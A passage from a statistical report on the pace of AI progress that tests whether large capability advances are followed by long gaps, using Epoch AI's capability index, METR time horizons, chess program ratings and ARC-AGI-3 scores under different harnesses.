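| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 1.29 | 23 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 1.13 | 56 | 28 |
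| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 2.06 | 28 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 3.38 | 49 | None by June |

The correlations below are this report's own calculations from these figures. For the 15 advances from February 2024 to March 2026, the correlation between an advance's size and the gap after it is 0.65. The trend model in the running example gives 0.63, so this at first looks like good evidence for a trend.

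But the result depends on two releases, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1. They were by far the largest advances, and the two longest of the 15 gaps came after them. Without these two releases, the correlation is −0.20. If the gaps had fallen in random order, the two largest advances would have come before the two longest gaps only 1 time in 105. That would be fairly strong evidence if the two models were separate discoveries, but they are closer to one observation than two because both came out of the same work on reasoning.

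The size of an advance also correlates with the gap *before* it, at 0.57 for the 15 advances from April 2024 to April 2026, which neither model predicts. Companies might cause this by holding back a release until it is clearly better, but the correlation again depends on the same two releases and is 0.02 without them. The two correlations also partly describe the same few months, because the 96 days between o1-mini and o1 are both the gap after o1-mini and the gap before o1.

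| Comparison | All advances | Without o1-mini and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and gap before, from April 2024 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with Claude 3 Opus added | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Size and gap after, from February 2024 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| The same, with GPT-4 added | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The second row adds one advance, Claude 3 Opus, which raised the frontier by only one point after 352 days. Including it removes the correlation between the size of an advance and the gap before it.

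The same 352 days have the opposite effect in the last row, because they are also the gap *after* GPT-4. Epoch's list starts with GPT-4, so it gives no size for that advance. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from late 2023 and early 2024 score 8 to 12 points below GPT-4. If GPT-4's advance was about that large, the largest advance on record came before the longest gap, and the correlation with the following gap rises to between 0.76 and 0.89. That would favour the trend model, but the result would again depend on one point, and on a poorly supported score. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

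### Why sixteen advances are too few

With the o1 releases included, the correlation is 0.65, with a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.87. Without them, it is −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.40. The first interval excludes zero and the second excludes the trend model's 0.63, so an analyst could reject either model depending on whether they count those two releases. The usual formula for these intervals also assumes that the sizes of advances follow a bell curve, but they plainly don't, since two are larger than six points and many are only one or two.

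The rank correlation, which limits the influence of the o1 releases, is 0.28 for the following gap and 0.20 for the preceding one. The interval for the following gap is roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which includes both models' predictions.

Other comparisons are no more decisive. The correlation is 0.36 between the sizes of successive advances and 0.26 between successive gaps. An advance's size is almost unrelated to its date (−0.10), whereas improvements shrink over time on the individual benchmarks that Erdil and Sevilla studied.

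The scores also change between editions of Epoch AI's list. In a later edition, with data from 1 September 2026, the correlation with the preceding gap is 0.46 instead of 0.57, while the correlation with the following gap stays at 0.65. The later edition also adds an advance, as Claude Fable 5 moves from 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro to 0.8 points ahead. ProPakistani, a news site, had reported a one-point lead for Fable 5 in June. Both of Epoch's differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 covers more than six points.

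If Fable 5 set a record, it was a small advance followed by at least 84 days without another. Counting that unfinished gap as 84 days lowers the correlation between the size of an advance and the length of the gap after it from 0.65 to 0.54. Whether the data show an advance can depend on the month in which someone downloads them.

### A jump and a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the shape of the trend. It fits eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

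| Curve | How the expected score grows |
|---|---|
| Straight line | At a constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Along separate lines for reasoning models and others |
| Bent line | At a constant pace, with at most one change if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | Slightly faster as time passes |
| Quadratic | With steady acceleration |
| Power law | As a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | By a growing amount each year |
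| Hyperbolic | Towards infinity at a finite date |

To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to only the early data, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They also prepared four versions of the data: one with only the models that set a record, one with the main numbered releases from three companies, and two with daily values of the frontier. The daily values guard against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

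On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single line. Across these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one measure, so the study does not establish an exact rate.

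A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing no acceleration. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can use the results for training. General progress may therefore have sped up less than progress on those three measures. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to rule out a break in the trend.

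### Did the gain from reasoning last?

Epoch's later edition of the ECI is detailed enough to separate the jump from the change in pace. It has one line for the records of reasoning models, rising by about 14 points a year, and another for earlier and non-reasoning models, rising by about 6. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. The estimate is rough, because individual models at that date could have scored several points above or below either line.

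By June 2026 the gap between the lines had grown to about 18 points. About a quarter of it came from the original jump and the rest from the faster pace. The old line would reach a score of 170 in the middle of 2030. Adding the jump but keeping the old pace would move that date to autumn 2029, and adding both the jump and the faster pace would move it to January 2027.

Scores since o1 are hard to reconcile with a trend model tied to the old line. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7, while the old line stood at 134.3. The line would not have reached o1's score until about April 2026, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the record within about a hundred days. Non-reasoning models stayed near the old line, but they were no longer the best systems. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.6, five points below o1.

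GPT-4 was more like an outlier. On its release it was about three points above the old line, or six months ahead. The line passed its score in September 2023, and when Claude 3 Opus took the lead five months later, it was below the line. GPT-4's lead over the old line disappeared while the lead from the other large jump kept growing, so an average of the two would describe neither. The GPT-4 comparison needs some caution because Epoch fitted the old line afterwards, to ten records that include GPT-4.

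A defender of the trend model can also measure o1 against the new line. The model was 1.6 points above it, or about six weeks ahead, but the next record was 0.4 points below it, and the lead was gone by March 2025. Whether o1's gain lasted depends on whether "the trend" means progress before reasoning models or since. The move to reasoning looks like an advance with a permanent effect, but the effects of luck on individual reasoning models may still be temporary.

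Epoch's study cannot settle that smaller question, because all eight curves depend only on the date and the kind of model. None of them starts from the latest score, as a forecast based on random advances would.

The later edition contains 13 records by reasoning models, from o1-mini to Fable 5, which allows a small test. For each of the last eight, one can forecast the score on its release date using only the earlier records. One method extends a straight line fitted to those records. The other starts from the latest record and assumes that scores keep rising at their average pace since o1-mini. The typical error (root mean square) is 1.4 points for the first method and 1.3 points for the second, so they perform about equally well.

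Each model of progress gave the more accurate forecast about as often as the other. GPT-5 Pro set a record but scored more than two points below both forecasts. The line then predicted Gemini 3 Pro almost exactly, while the forecast from the latest record was 1.3 points too low, as if GPT-5 Pro's low score had been temporary bad luck. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above the line's forecast but only 1.2 above the other, because GPT-5.4 Pro was already above the line. Records come so close together that neither forecast can go far wrong before the next record, and a test over longer periods would need many more years of data.

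The more practical dispute is about how long the faster pace will continue. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that companies had begun to scale up methods that were still cheap, so they could improve quickly for a while before the methods became much more expensive. He also pointed out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI could have been helping researchers write code. If he is right, the gains made since 2024 will remain but the pace will fall back, as it would if researchers found a new stock of ideas and used up the easy ones first.

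AI progress shows no sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, an undated page, shows a best ECI score of 173, which the reasoning line does not reach until March 2027. The line's value in late November 2026 is 168.6, and a new record then has a 90% chance of falling between 165 and 175, so 173 would be high but not extraordinary. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the index is calculated. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation changed its statistical method on 4 November. The score for GPT-5.2 on the model's page is nearly two points higher than in the September data.

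### METR's time horizons

METR's measure also shows progress speeding up, though there is more disagreement about how much. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Ten doublings would take 5.4 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.4 years at the fastest.

When Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend, it found a smaller change, a 40% increase in pace from October 2024. If the earlier doubling time was about 196 days, the new one is about 140 days, or ten doublings in 3.8 years. On the ECI, the same approach gave a 90% increase from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen before a sudden rise to pass near it. The date of the bend is therefore a poor guide to when the cause of the rise appeared.

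A jump can also look like faster growth, as it may have in Anthropic's April 2026 estimate of its own pace. Suppose the horizon had doubled every 196 days throughout 2024 and 2025, apart from a single jump halfway through. For a line fitted to those two years to show a doubling time of 89 days, the jump would have to have multiplied the horizon by eight. With a smaller jump, the pace would also have to have increased, and Epoch's study favoured this combination.

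METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models accurately, though these models should be the best evidence. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Forecasters therefore know that the model was strong, but not how far it was from what they expected, so they cannot work out how much of that difference lasted. If later models also score "at least 16 hours", the chart will appear flat however fast they improve.

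Even below that ceiling, corrections to the measurements can be as large as the apparent departures from the trend. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fast pace, so models that had looked a month ahead of the trend could have been on it.

### One task at a time

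Before reasoning models appeared, some people doubted that AI progress had any predictable pattern. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance compared results on many separate tasks for different sizes of DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM. She found almost no correlation between how much performance on a task improved from one model size to the next and how much it improved at the following size.

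That sounds like independence, but two opposite effects could also cancel out. Luck in one model's score pushes the correlation between successive gains down, as scatter does in the trend model. Real differences between tasks push it up, because some tasks improve steadily faster than others. If the true pace has variance *V* across tasks and each score contains random error with variance *N*, the correlation is

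(*V* − *N*) ÷ (*V* + 2*N*)

This is zero when *V* equals *N*. If both have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the test detects nothing even though tasks differ substantially and lastingly in how fast they improve. Limits on scores would also hide a pattern, since a task whose score has risen from 30% to 90% can gain only ten more points.

Later work found performance more predictable. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI forecast the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing as those used for the forecast. The average error was 18 percentage points for individual tasks, though these forecasts were still better than chance, and 6 points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. If the errors on different tasks had been independent, averaging 23 of them would have reduced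 the error to about 4 points. Some of the error was probably common to many tasks, as it would be if a model were better or worse overall than you would expect from the computing used to train it.

So progress can be regular on an index of many tasks even when it is erratic on each one. The ECI's line is smooth partly because of this averaging, and it would look smooth whether the part of each surprise shared across tasks lasted or faded.

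### Thirty years of chess

Chess programs have a much longer record than language models. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated them since 1984 by having them play one another. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed difference in points means a fixed ratio between two players' expected scores. The top rating on the association's list rose from about 1,630 in 1984 to about 2,935 in 2007, an average of 57 points a year. Over that period, programmers and chip makers replaced nearly all of the software and hardware.

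In 2008 the top rating rose by about 300 points, to roughly 3,240. This put it more than four years ahead of the earlier trend, a large jump for this series but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The top rating then hardly changed for five years. In 2013 it was still about 3,240, slightly below the roughly 3,275 that the earlier trend would have reached by then.

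On the chart, the jump and the pause after it match what the trend model predicts for an outlier. The new leader was a program called Rybka 3. But the association had also replaced its single-core test computer with a faster four-core one, which it was still using in 2013. The jump came partly from better hardware that had been available for some time, and the pause came partly from keeping that hardware while computers elsewhere improved. This testing schedule would have produced a similar pattern from steady progress, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether Rybka's lead faded because ordinary programs caught up.

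To use the thirty yearly ratings, a researcher would need to rate old and new programs on the same computer and separately measure what faster computers add. The ratings would then be almost enough to test whether surprises fade at once, which takes about 26 changes.

### Two scores on one day

The size of an AI advance can depend just as heavily on how the model is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model was released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another one. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for example by passing on the state of the puzzle and controlling what the model keeps in view. The second harness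 used features OpenAI designed to manage this information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure and describes the test as saturated. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other companies' models. Both results are real. The higher one is closer to what a customer can get from the model with OpenAI's own tools, but a record of advances needs the lower one because it comes from testing each model under the same conditions.

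The foundation reported about 0.5% for the best model when it launched the test in the spring, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Comparing the odds of success against failure, the scale Erdil and Sevilla used for benchmarks, shows how much the harness matters.

| Step | Change in score | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spring to July 2026 | 0.5% to 30.2% | 6.4 |
| July to September, standard harness | 30.2% to 62.7% | 2.0 |
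| July to September, OpenAI's features | 30.2% to 99.9% | 11.2 |

With the standard harness, the large advance came in July and GPT-6 Astra was a modest step after it, but with the other harness GPT-6 Astra was by far the larger advance. A researcher who correlated the sizes of advances with the gaps between them would therefore get different results depending on the harness, even with the same models and dates. The last row also mixes two changes, because OpenAI introduced its features together with its model, much as the Swedish testers' new computer arrived with Rybka 3.

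The test may also be unable to measure later progress. At 99.9%, there is almost nothing left to gain, so the score will stay flat whether the field stalls or keeps advancing. A later model could still improve on 62.7% by several doublings of the odds, and how long that took would be evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra's lead lasts.
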